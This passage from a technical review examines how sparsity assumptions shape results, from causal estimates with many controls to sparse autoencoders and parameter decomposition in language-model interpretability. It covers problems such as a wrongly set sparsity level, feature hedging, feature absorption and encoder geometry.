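This reply weakens the claim that particular data sets are dense. The random columns did best in the two smallest data sets, with 90 and 68 observations, where the evidence about each predictor is weakest and the prior matters most. But Fava and Lopes used only one pair of random columns per data set, and they agree that nobody should assume sparsity in economic data without evidence. The held-out predictions are better evidence than the inclusion probabilities, because a badly misleading prior would have made those predictions less accurate.

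### When the choice of basis changes the answer

Giannone and colleagues also warn that sparsity depends on how one writes the predictors. If the outcome depends only on the average of 100 predictors, the model has 100 nonzero coefficients in the original predictors but one in a basis that includes the average. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) measures how much this matters when estimating a single causal effect while controlling for many other variables.

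One of their examples is age. Suppose the effect of age on the outcome jumps once, at 40. A variable for "over 40" captures it with one coefficient. If the researcher instead uses a separate variable for each year of age except a baseline year, about half the coefficients are nonzero, whichever year is the baseline. Ordinary least squares gives the same causal estimate either way, but a method that relies on sparsity may not.

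Kolesár and colleagues re-examined three published studies. In one, on whether legal abortion reduced crime, some of the 303 control variables were redundant, and there were about 3 × 10¹² ways to choose which to drop. The original estimate for violent crime was −0.160, with a standard error of 0.112. Dropping different redundant variables gave estimates from −0.216 to −0.109. Shifting the zero point of the variables before squaring and multiplying them gave estimates from −0.239 to +0.107, so even the sign depended on a choice that seldom gets attention. In a study of Black workers' jobs after the Second World War, the estimate ranged from 0.242 to 0.657 depending on which redundant variables were dropped.

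They illustrate how rare a sparse basis is with an example in which only one of p controls has a nonzero coefficient. After a random rotation of the basis, the chance that the new coefficients are even approximately sparse is roughly p^(−p/4), which is below 10⁻²¹ for 50 controls. Researchers don't choose bases at random, but the calculation shows that an arbitrary choice is unlikely to make the coefficients sparse.

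They also built two kinds of test for sparsity. One checks whether the Lasso fits almost as well as least squares on all the controls, as it should if only a few matter. The other checks whether the causal estimates from least squares and from a method that relies on sparsity differ by more than chance would explain if sparsity held. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of seven outcomes across the three studies. For five of the seven, every alternative way of writing the controls failed at least one test.

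Both papers use the murder data. The test did not reject sparsity when predicting murder rates from the controls (p = 0.43), which agrees with what Giannone and colleagues found. The causal method also requires sparsity when predicting abortion rates from the same controls, but the test rejected it there (p = 0.004). The same controls can therefore give a sparse model for predicting one variable and a dense model for predicting another.

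Nobody has worked out how reliably the tests detect dense coefficients, so passing them is weak evidence of sparsity. Rejections are more informative, because in simulations the tests rarely rejected sparsity when it was true.

Some statisticians have modified the Lasso so that the choice of baseline category no longer matters. Kolesár and colleagues think this helps in simple cases but is hard to extend to controls with many interactions, and it still assumes that some basis in a chosen family is sparse. They agree that the problem is less serious for prediction, where errors average out over many cases and, unlike the error in a single causal effect, can be measured on a test set.

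For most studies, they recommend least squares on all the controls. If there are p controls and n observations, and the noise has the same variance for every observation, assuming sparsity reduces the variance of the estimate by at most about p/n. With one control for every five observations, the standard error falls by about 11% at best, which is a small gain for a risky assumption. In 62% of the papers they surveyed, the ratio of controls to observations was even lower.

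That advice fails when there are more coefficients than observations, because least squares then has infinitely many solutions. Recovering features in superposition from a single activation always has this problem, even with the correct dictionary, because there are more features than dimensions. Researchers then have to restrict the coefficients in some way, and Kolesár and colleagues argue that they should justify the restriction with knowledge of the subject instead of relying on their software's defaults.

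## Learning the dictionary: what happens when the sparsity level is wrong

An SAE has to learn its dictionary and its latents together, from activations alone. This makes the choice of sparsity level riskier than in the previous section, where the dictionary was known. A limit that is too strict leaves features out of the code, but it cannot change the directions in a known dictionary. When the dictionary is learned, training can also shift those directions to compensate for the missing features.

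### When sparse data determine the dictionary

Sparse data can reveal a dictionary because different combinations of features overlap. Suppose two features are active on each input. Activations that combine features 1 and 2 fill one plane, and activations that combine features 1 and 3 fill another. The planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a general version. They assume that at most k of the m features are active on any input, and that no two codes this sparse produce the same activation. Given enough samples of every combination of k features, any m-column dictionary that reproduces the data with at most k active latents per input must be the true one, up to the order and scale of its columns, regardless of which algorithm found it.

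Drawing k + 1 random samples for each combination of k active features is sufficient, but the total can be very large. With 50 features and 11 active at a time, there are 37 billion combinations, which makes about 450 billion samples.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extend the result to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, the error in each recovered direction is at most proportional to the noise. The noise can include modelling error, so small departures from exact sparsity cause only small errors in the directions. Garfinkle and Hillar also allow the learned dictionary to have too many columns, although this weakens the guarantee. For example, if there are 1,000 features and each occurs in ten different combinations of ten, a dictionary of 1,050 columns that fits the data must contain at least 550 of the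 true directions, up to noise. With 1,100 columns, the minimum falls to 100.

Those two theorems describe dictionaries that fit the data but give no method for finding one. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) study a criterion that picks the dictionary with unit-length columns that reproduces the data with the smallest total L1 norm. In their model, each coefficient is nonzero with probability p, so some samples may have many active features. They prove that the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum if the number of samples exceeds a constant times K log K, where K is the number of columns, and if the columns do not overlap too much. For each column, the square root of the summed squared overlaps with all the others must be below about 1 − p. If 101 columns all overlap equally, the largest permitted overlap is 0.09 at p = 0.1 and 0.05 at p = 0.5, so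 the tolerance shrinks gradually as the data become denser. However, the proof covers only dictionaries with as many columns as dimensions, which excludes superposition, and a local minimum helps only if training starts near it.

If the designer sets k too small, there may be no dictionary that fits the data, and the uniqueness theorems then give no guarantee. If k is too large, wrong dictionaries can fit perfectly. For example, two features with perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ might never be active together, while the SAE may use two latents at once. The SAE can then learn d₁ − 0.2d₂ and d₂ − 0.2d₁ instead and still reproduce both features exactly. Adding 0.2 times the second direction to the first gives 0.96d₁, which can be rescaled to d₁, and the same works for d₂.

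In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compare the true dictionary with rivals of any size and sparsity. They assume that the data thoroughly cover every combination of features and that sparse codes can be recovered from the activations. Under these assumptions, any rival that fits exactly must allow at least as many active latents as the true dictionary does, and at least twice as many if it has fewer columns.

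It is unclear how far this applies to SAEs. Nelson and colleagues point out that little is known about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions. They also suspect that an SAE's nearly linear encoder is too simple to compute the codes the theorems assume.

### Where training can get stuck

Training can also stop at a wrong dictionary when the sparsity level is right. Using their approximation for very sparse features, Tang and colleagues show that finding the best decoder for a fixed encoder is a convex problem, so it has no false minima. The same holds for finding the best encoder for a fixed decoder, as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features. But there are points where neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve while the other stays fixed.

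Their example has two perpendicular features and two latents. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while the second never fires. The squared error is 1/2 for each feature, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce it. They prove that, with at least as many latents as features, such a point exists for every way of dividing the features among latents that gives some latent two or more, provided an encoder can produce that division.

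Signs of this failure are that the loss is higher than it needs to be and some latents may never fire. When Tang and colleagues trained an SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, restarting the dead latents after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss. On their benchmark of 1,000 known features, pinning some latents to known feature directions raised one type of SAE's recovery of the remaining features from 84.8% to 89.4%. Two other types recovered none of the remaining features by the same strict standard, with or without pinning.

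### Eleven active features, five active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe a failure that does not show up in the loss. They generated synthetic activations from 50 perpendicular features in a 100-dimensional space, with random correlations in when the features were active. On average, 11 features were active at once, a number they call the true L0. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more than others.

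With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned the true features from only 15 million samples, which suggests that the sample sizes in the uniqueness theorems are far larger than necessary. With L0 set to 5, every latent mixed several correlated features, and the latents for the most common features were the most damaged.

The researchers also built an SAE from the 50 true directions and limited it to L0 = 5. On 100,000 synthetic activations, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, whose latents were wrong.

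A smaller experiment, with five features and a true L0 of 2, shows what gets mixed. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with L0 = 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the fifth, with a positive sign if the correlation was positive and a negative sign if it was negative. When there was no correlation, they picked up none of it. The mixing increased as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

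Negative mixing may be the bigger problem in language, where most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that also contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

### Why training leaves the true dictionary

Their first theorem concerns two perpendicular features and an SAE with two latents, only one of which may fire on each input. In their example, feature 1 is active alone on 40% of inputs, both features are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. Active features have the value 1. The true dictionary loses feature 2 whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent instead points along 0.6d₁ + 0.4d₂, it imperfectly reconstructs both the inputs with feature 1 alone and those with both features, but the average error falls to 0.154.

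An even better solution to the example has one latent along d₁ and another along d₁ + d₂. Its error is zero because feature 2 is never active alone, but no latent represents feature 2.

The second theorem covers any number of features. Start from the true dictionary and tilt latent i slightly towards feature j, so that its direction becomes

(dᵢ + εdⱼ)/√(1 + ε²)

Consider the inputs on which latent i fires and feature j is active, but the limit excludes latent j. If the two features have values mᵢ and mⱼ, their reconstruction error changes from mⱼ² to

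(mⱼ − εmᵢ)²/(1 + ε²)

For small ε, this saves about 2εmᵢmⱼ. On all other inputs, the tilt adds an error at most proportional to ε². If ε is small enough, the saving exceeds the added error, so the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. Gradient descent moves away from it even if training starts there.

With values of 1, for example, a tilt of ε = 0.1 reduces the error by about 0.2 on each input where the limit excludes feature j, and increases it by about 0.01 on each input where feature i is active without j. The tilt therefore reduces the total error if the first kind of input is more than a twentieth as common as the second. If the first kind is rarer, a smaller tilt still reduces the total error, so the damage begins gradually as the limit starts to exclude features.

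The theorem applies whenever some inputs have more active features than the limit allows. A plain TopK SAE applies the limit k to each input separately, so setting k to the average number of active features would still be too low for many inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their findings to hold for plain TopK SAEs but did not test any.

The experiments don't fully match the theorem. The theorem assumes positive feature values and an SAE without offsets, so features are always pushed towards positive mixing, even when they are uncorrelated. The trained SAEs showed no mixing between uncorrelated features and negative mixing between negatively correlated ones. A likely reason is that a trained SAE's offset can supply each feature's average value. Mixing then helps only by predicting departures from that average, so it takes the same sign as the correlation.

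### Too low is worse than too high

Setting L0 too high also produced wrong latents. At L0 = 18, the SAE mixed some features together but still learned many correctly. This error differs from setting L0 too low because the true dictionary can reconstruct perfectly when the limit lets every active feature through. A wrong dictionary can then reconstruct equally well, as the tilted pair of directions did earlier, but no better. When the limit is too low, wrong dictionaries reconstruct strictly better than the true one, and training moves towards them.

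Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried changing L0 during training, moving it steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and keeping it there for another 5,000. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 started at 20, but many latents were still wrong at the end when it started at 2. They think the mixed latents form a local minimum that training can't easily leave, even after L0 is corrected. If so, someone who doesn't know the right L0 should start high and lower it.

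### Better reconstruction from worse latents

Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the SAE with less error at the same L0. In the toy model, the true dictionary had more error than the trained SAEs whenever L0 was below 11, so a researcher comparing them at those L0 values would have rejected it.

This is why the failure is not graceful, even though the mixing begins gradually. Reconstruction error falls as the latents get worse, so it doesn't reflect the harm. Testing on new data doesn't help, because the theorems concern expected error, and the wrong dictionary reconstructs new activations better than the correct one. The error does fall as L0 rises towards its true value, but allowing more latents normally reduces error, so a researcher may mistake the excess for the usual error from sparsity.

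Here the model is wrong, not just the prior. The SAE can represent the true dictionary but not the true codes, which have more active latents than it allows. The best dictionary for the codes it can represent is different from the true one. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression had a similar problem, where the explanations that predicted best together were individually poor.

The mixing also affects attempts to steer a language model by adding a latent's direction to its activations. If the latent mixes correlated features, steering changes all of them at once, perhaps in combinations that never otherwise occur in the model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they did not test it.

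### Finding the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure called decoder pairwise cosine similarity, the average of |cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)| over all pairs of dictionary directions. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, if the features are perpendicular and every latent also contains one shared feature with weight 0.2, each pair has a similarity of 0.04 instead of zero.

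In the toy model, this measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest at roughly the true L0 when the 50 features had only 40 dimensions to share and so had to overlap.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. As a separate check, they used more than 100 probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can predict a label. For Llama, the similarity measure had a clear minimum. For one layer of Gemma, the minimum lay within a long, nearly flat region. In both cases, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near that value. Most of the publicly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

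Probing performance is useful evidence because the SAE's loss does not include it. But it does not establish that about 200 features are active at once, since latents can predict labels well without matching the model's own features. There may also be no single correct L0. In another layer of Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner at L0 = 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK at high L0. In the toy model, they settled near the correct L0 across a wide range of penalty strengths.

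Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure mainly for ruling out sparsity levels that are clearly too low. The measure also relies on the true directions being nearly perpendicular. If related features in a language model have overlapping directions, the dictionary whose directions are least similar to each other may be the wrong one. The measure also cannot detect the wrong angle in the rotated Gaussian example, because the two axes are perpendicular at every angle, so their similarity is always zero.

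### Too few latents

A dictionary that is too small can cause the same mixing, called feature hedging (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). In the simplest experiment in *Feature Hedging*, an SAE with a single latent had to reconstruct two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned only feature 1. The SAE's offset contained feature 2 with a weight of 0.2, the feature's average value. This supports the explanation above for why uncorrelated features did not mix.

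When feature 2 could be active only alongside feature 1, the latent mixed the two. Suppose feature 1 is active alone on 30% of inputs and both are active on 10%, always with the value 1. A latent along d₁ has an average squared error of 0.1. Turning it 17° towards d₂ reduces the error to 0.07, the lowest possible. If the two percentages are swapped, the best angle is 40°.

A stronger L1 penalty does not help here, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the correct one. It does not help with negatively correlated features either. It can help when the correlation is positive but weak, because a mixed latent also fires when feature 2 is active alone, which adds to the penalty. In the experiments with merely correlated features, an SAE with enough latents for both features learned them correctly.

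To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAE on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new latent's direction more than along random ones. For Gemma-2-2b, the shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was smaller in larger SAEs but did not reach zero, even with 65,536 latents. In one case, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets.

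Adding latents reduces hedging, but it worsens feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one takes over.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about small dictionaries. They prove that a dictionary with too few columns still recovers a feature, to any chosen accuracy, if that feature is sufficiently more common than all the features left out of the dictionary combined. The proof assumes that the number of active latents is correct and that no feature always occurs with another. The guarantee covers few features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−1.5), a dictionary of 32,768 columns is guaranteed to recover only about 32 features, up to a constant factor. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share.

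They also trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. This is good evidence that small SAEs do not learn arbitrary directions, but they could still be hedging a lot. The threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45°, so a latent that hedging had moved 17° or even 40° from the correct direction would still match it.

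In some cases, a latent for a general feature, such as words that begin with "a", got worse as the SAE grew and then improved again at the largest sizes. The larger SAEs had more active latents, up to 128 compared with 32 in the smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They conclude that the sparsity limit may have caused most of the problem.

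## Hierarchy, geometry and time: other assumptions inside sparse autoencoders

Feature absorption, the problem that gets worse as an SAE grows, comes from a hierarchy among the features. Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" and "snake" by perpendicular directions of length 1. Whenever the word "snake" appears, both features are active, and the activation is the sum of the two directions. An SAE with the true directions needs two latents, each with value 1, so the L1 norm of its code is 2. If the "snake" latent points along the sum instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone, and the L1 norm falls to √2. The "starts with S" latent then stays off for "snake" but still fires on other words that start with S.

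Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, so reconstruction error cannot reveal absorption, and more data cannot correct the prior's preference for the merged latent.

### Absorption in language models

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem and reproduced it with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned all four. When feature 1 fired only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two feature directions.

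They found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on most words that start with S, but on "short" a latent for that particular word fired instead. The "short" latent overlapped a fifth as much with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

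To measure how often this happens, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to read a word's first letter from the activations. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that did not activate the SAE's main latents for that letter. They counted a case as absorption if another latent overlapped with the probe's direction and affected the model's answer much more than any other latent did. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words starting with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

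Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and the rate rose with more latents and with lower L0. The count is probably too low, because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of SAE tests, extended the measure to cover both. In a comparison using the suite, a standard BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 had an absorption rate of 0.49. These figures all come from spelling features, whose hierarchy is unusually strict, so absorption may be more or less common for other features.

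Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for the opposite outcome, in which one general latent replaces several specific ones. In their model, each specific feature is a shared parent direction plus its own perpendicular part of length α. If k of them are active at once, coding each one separately takes k latents and leaves no error. Using only the parent takes one latent but leaves a squared error of α²k. If each active latent adds λ to the loss, the parent alone is cheaper when

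λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active features and 0.31 for five. With one active feature there is no threshold, since both options use one latent and only the parent leaves an error. This kind of absorption shows up in reconstruction error, unlike the loss of "starts with S" on "snake".

Zhang and colleagues also compared the directions in SAEs for a small language model, Pythia-160m, with families of related nouns. They measured how much better the dictionary matched each parent noun than its children. The differences followed the order that the paper's theory predicts, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. The researchers chose this measure without using these families, but only after family size had dominated the measure they originally planned. The SAEs also had a fixed limit on active latents instead of the penalty λ. The result therefore supports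 a link between hierarchy and dictionary geometry more than it supports the exact threshold.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs discourage the loss of general latents by changing the training loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several dictionary sizes, such as 2,048, 6,144 and so on up to 65,536. The main part of the loss is

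Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and the sum runs over the chosen sizes.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "snake" latent is not. On the word "snake", the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the "starts with S" latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, so absorption now raises the loss. This penalty disappears if both latents first appear in the same dictionary, because every dictionary then contains both or neither.

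On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent to represent a first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train and explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, so a researcher choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have picked the BatchTopK SAE despite its higher absorption rate.

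Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on two tests of how well latents isolate a concept, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. These gains are weak evidence, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found both tests unreliable. When the tests removed 500 latents, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained. On synthetic data with known features, better SAEs scored lower on spurious correlation removal when the test removed many latents.

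Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide better evidence in *SynthSAEBench*. They generated activations from 16,384 known features, about two-thirds of them in hierarchies, and trained five types of SAE on the activations. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, despite poor reconstruction, but their latents were still imperfect detectors. The best average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97.

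*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested training of Matryoshka SAEs does not guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

### When there is no hierarchy

Nested training can also invent a hierarchy. Suppose two perpendicular features often occur together, but neither implies the other. Each is active alone on 10% of inputs and both are active on 20%, always with the value 1. A Matryoshka SAE without offsets has three latents, and the first must also reconstruct the input alone. Compare two dictionaries:

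| First latent | Other latents | Error, first latent alone | Error, all latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | d₂ and a spare | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| d₁ + d₂ | d₁ − d₂ and d₂ − d₁ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The second dictionary has the lower training loss, although it consists of a general latent that matches no feature and two specific latents that point in opposite directions. The final reconstruction error is zero for both dictionaries, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A standard SAE with three latents would also make a mistake here by using the spare latent for the combination d₁ + d₂, but it would keep both true directions.

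Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) observed a similar distortion in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. They trained SAEs on 20 synthetic features, made up of 11 parents and nine children. Three of the parents had three children each. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs merged children with their parents but preserved the similarities between features at the same level. The Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but gave siblings directions that were too opposed to each other.

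In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs still performed best when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the hierarchy. The distortion on flat structure therefore need not outweigh the benefits, at least when the SAE has far fewer latents than the data has features.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa and colleagues proposed a different design, the matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE). Its encoder picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used. This suits a hierarchy in which child features add something perpendicular to their parents, while sibling features may overlap.

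On the 20 synthetic features, the MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the similarities between siblings when siblings overlapped moderately, but it recovered both less well when they overlapped strongly. Costa and colleagues warn that the design may work poorly on flat or categorical data.

They also found that MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than other SAEs at the same sparsity on four vision models, and took this as indirect evidence that MP-SAEs find features that a linear encoder misses. But in SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, MP-SAEs reconstructed activations best but recovered those features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, the MP-SAEs reconstructed even better while their latents got worse. They conclude that the flexible encoder uses accidental overlaps between features. This could also explain the vision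 results, so better reconstruction is not enough to show that an MP-SAE has found real structure in a vision model.

### Each encoder suits a different geometry

The encoder also builds in assumptions, separate from those in the penalty and the training loss. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies the region of activation space in which each latent fires. A ReLU latent fires when w·x + b is positive, so this region is always one side of a flat boundary. For a latent to fire for just one concept, such a boundary must separate that concept from all the others.

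Suppose three equally common concepts form clusters at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin, all in the same direction. A ReLU latent that fires on the middle cluster must also fire on at least one of the others, so at most half of its firings are correct. The model itself is wrong here, since no choice of weights gives the middle concept its own latent. But a single latent along the shared direction reconstructs all three clusters exactly, so the reconstruction error can be zero despite this failure.

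In a TopK SAE, latents compete to fire, which makes the regions where each one fires more flexible. Hindupur and colleagues show that this encoder suits concepts that differ in angle and need the same number of dimensions. They also designed SpaDE, an encoder that measures the squared distance from the activation to each learned point and converts these distances into nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Points that are too far away get zero weight.

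| Encoder | Where a latent fires | Can isolate concepts without a flat boundary between them | Adapts to concepts of different dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| TopK | A set of cones | Only if they differ in angle | No |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Yes, if they are far enough apart | Yes |

Hindupur and colleagues tested the first condition on clusters in two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but stayed below 0.5 on one that it could not. TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, and SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both.

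The test of the second condition used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so no small k suited all five. The other encoders used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. Reconstruction error reveals this failure only if it is measured separately for each concept, because the average over all inputs can look acceptable even when the highest-dimensional concepts are reconstructed badly.

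On activations from the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE's best latents also matched ten image classes more closely than the other SAEs' best latents did. However, the study focuses on concepts that exclude one another, such as image classes, while superposition mainly concerns features that are active together. SpaDE can also split one concept among several overly specialised latents. Hindupur and colleagues present it as an example of fitting an encoder to known geometry and do not claim it is best in general.

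SpaDE also changes what a dictionary entry means. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. A reconstruction from directions can extend as far as the latent values allow, while one from points is a weighted average of those points and must lie between them.

### Circles and other manifolds

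Some features need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues, cited by Hindupur and colleagues, found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A circle needs two dimensions, and a position on it, such as Tuesday, is not simply a larger or smaller amount of one feature. A circle is an example of a manifold, the general term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

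An SAE can reconstruct a circle exactly with only four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that SAEs with an L1 penalty can slightly reduce their loss by using more latents, each covering a smaller part of the circle.

This is because a point close to one of the directions can be coded with only a small coefficient on any other. If n latent directions are evenly spaced and each point on a circle of radius 1 has its sparsest exact code, the average L1 norm is tan(π/n)/(π/n). This equals 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 16. The average approaches 1 but never reaches it, so adding another latent always lowers it slightly.

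As an SAE grows, an added latent can either divide the circle further or represent a new feature. Suppose the circle is active on 10% of inputs and λ is 0.1. A 17th latent for the circle then reduces the loss by about as much as a latent for a new feature of size 1 that appears once in 60,000 inputs. If all the features still missing are rarer than that, dividing the circle further would reduce the loss more than representing one of them.

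The gain from the n-th latent on a circle shrinks roughly as 1/n³, so one circle would not use up a large dictionary. The gain shrinks more slowly on manifolds with more dimensions. If the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^(−1.5), a rough calculation suggests that a manifold with more than four dimensions could take most of the new latents. The toy experiment confirms that the incentive exists, but does not show how many latents real SAEs use this way.

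Reconstruction error does not reveal the problem, because the extra latents lower the loss and the circle remains well reconstructed. The problem may be visible in the dictionary, because neighbouring latents have similar directions. With 16 latents on a circle, each has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its neighbours. But a researcher who examines latents one at a time may see 16 separate features and miss the circle that connects them.

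A tight sparsity limit can also break up a manifold. Lubana and colleagues prove that if an SAE with low error can use no more latents than the manifold has dimensions, some neighbouring points must activate different sets of latents. The SAE then represents a smooth change in the activation as a switch from one set of latents to another.

### Independence over time

An SAE also has a prior about how the activations in a text relate to one another. Its training loss adds up a separate penalty for every token (a word or part of a word). Lubana and colleagues show that this corresponds to the prior

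P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × … × P(z_T)

where z_t contains the latents at token t. Under this prior, the latents at one token carry no information about those at the next, and the expected number of active latents is the same throughout the text.

Activations in language models contradict both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that describing an activation takes more dimensions later in the text, and that up to 80% of an activation's variance lies in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations.

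An independence prior still allows the latents to be dependent. If "snake" is active at ten successive tokens, an SAE can represent it at all ten. The prior matters most when several codes fit an activation almost equally well, because the SAE ignores any evidence from earlier tokens about which code is right.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer builds the predictable part from a weighted average of codes for earlier tokens, with no limit on how many latents it uses. A standard sparse encoder then represents the remainder, which is the novel part. The new prior assumes independence over time only for the novel part, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even this weaker assumption may be false.

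Temporal Feature Analysis and a BatchTopK SAE were both trained on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. Each explained 79% of the variance on web text, and their results on stories and code were also nearly equal. Reconstruction error therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either prior.

The two kinds of code did differ on other tests. In 50 stories with clear event boundaries, the predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while SAE codes showed little similarity in either case. Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. Grouping words by their predictable codes gave the correct reading, while grouping them by SAE codes gave the misleading one.

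Some of this advantage comes from the design. An average over earlier tokens changes slowly, so nearby tokens tend to have similar predictable codes whether or not the model represents events. A test that changed the model's behaviour avoids this objection. The researchers gave the model a random walk through a network of nine words, then edited its activation to represent a different word in the network. Edits made with the predictable codes changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words, and edits made with SAE codes did so for none.

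The method is also harder to interpret than a standard SAE, because the predictable part accounts for about three-quarters or more of the reconstruction's size and is too dense to read as a short list of active features. In a late layer of Llama, however, the novel part made up most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard SAEs may have the right prior for late layers, where a model may discard context it no longer needs to predict the next token. Training also sometimes failed on Llama models until they changed the sparse encoder from TopK to BatchTopK.

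## Splitting weights into low-rank parts

Parameter decomposition splits the weights a network uses to compute its activations, rather than describing the activations themselves as an SAE does. It treats all the weights as one long vector θ and looks for parameter components P₁, …, P_C, each a vector as long as θ.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, require the components to add up to θ. On any one input, a few components must be enough to reproduce the network's output. Each component must also be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and its matrices have low rank. For example, a network might use weights across several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. A single component could hold all of those weights, and removing it should not change the output on inputs where the fact is irrelevant.

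The first requirement ties the components to the network in a way that no SAE loss does. But a vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways, so the choice among them depends mostly on the other two requirements, a sparsity prior and a low-rank prior.

### The description-length objective

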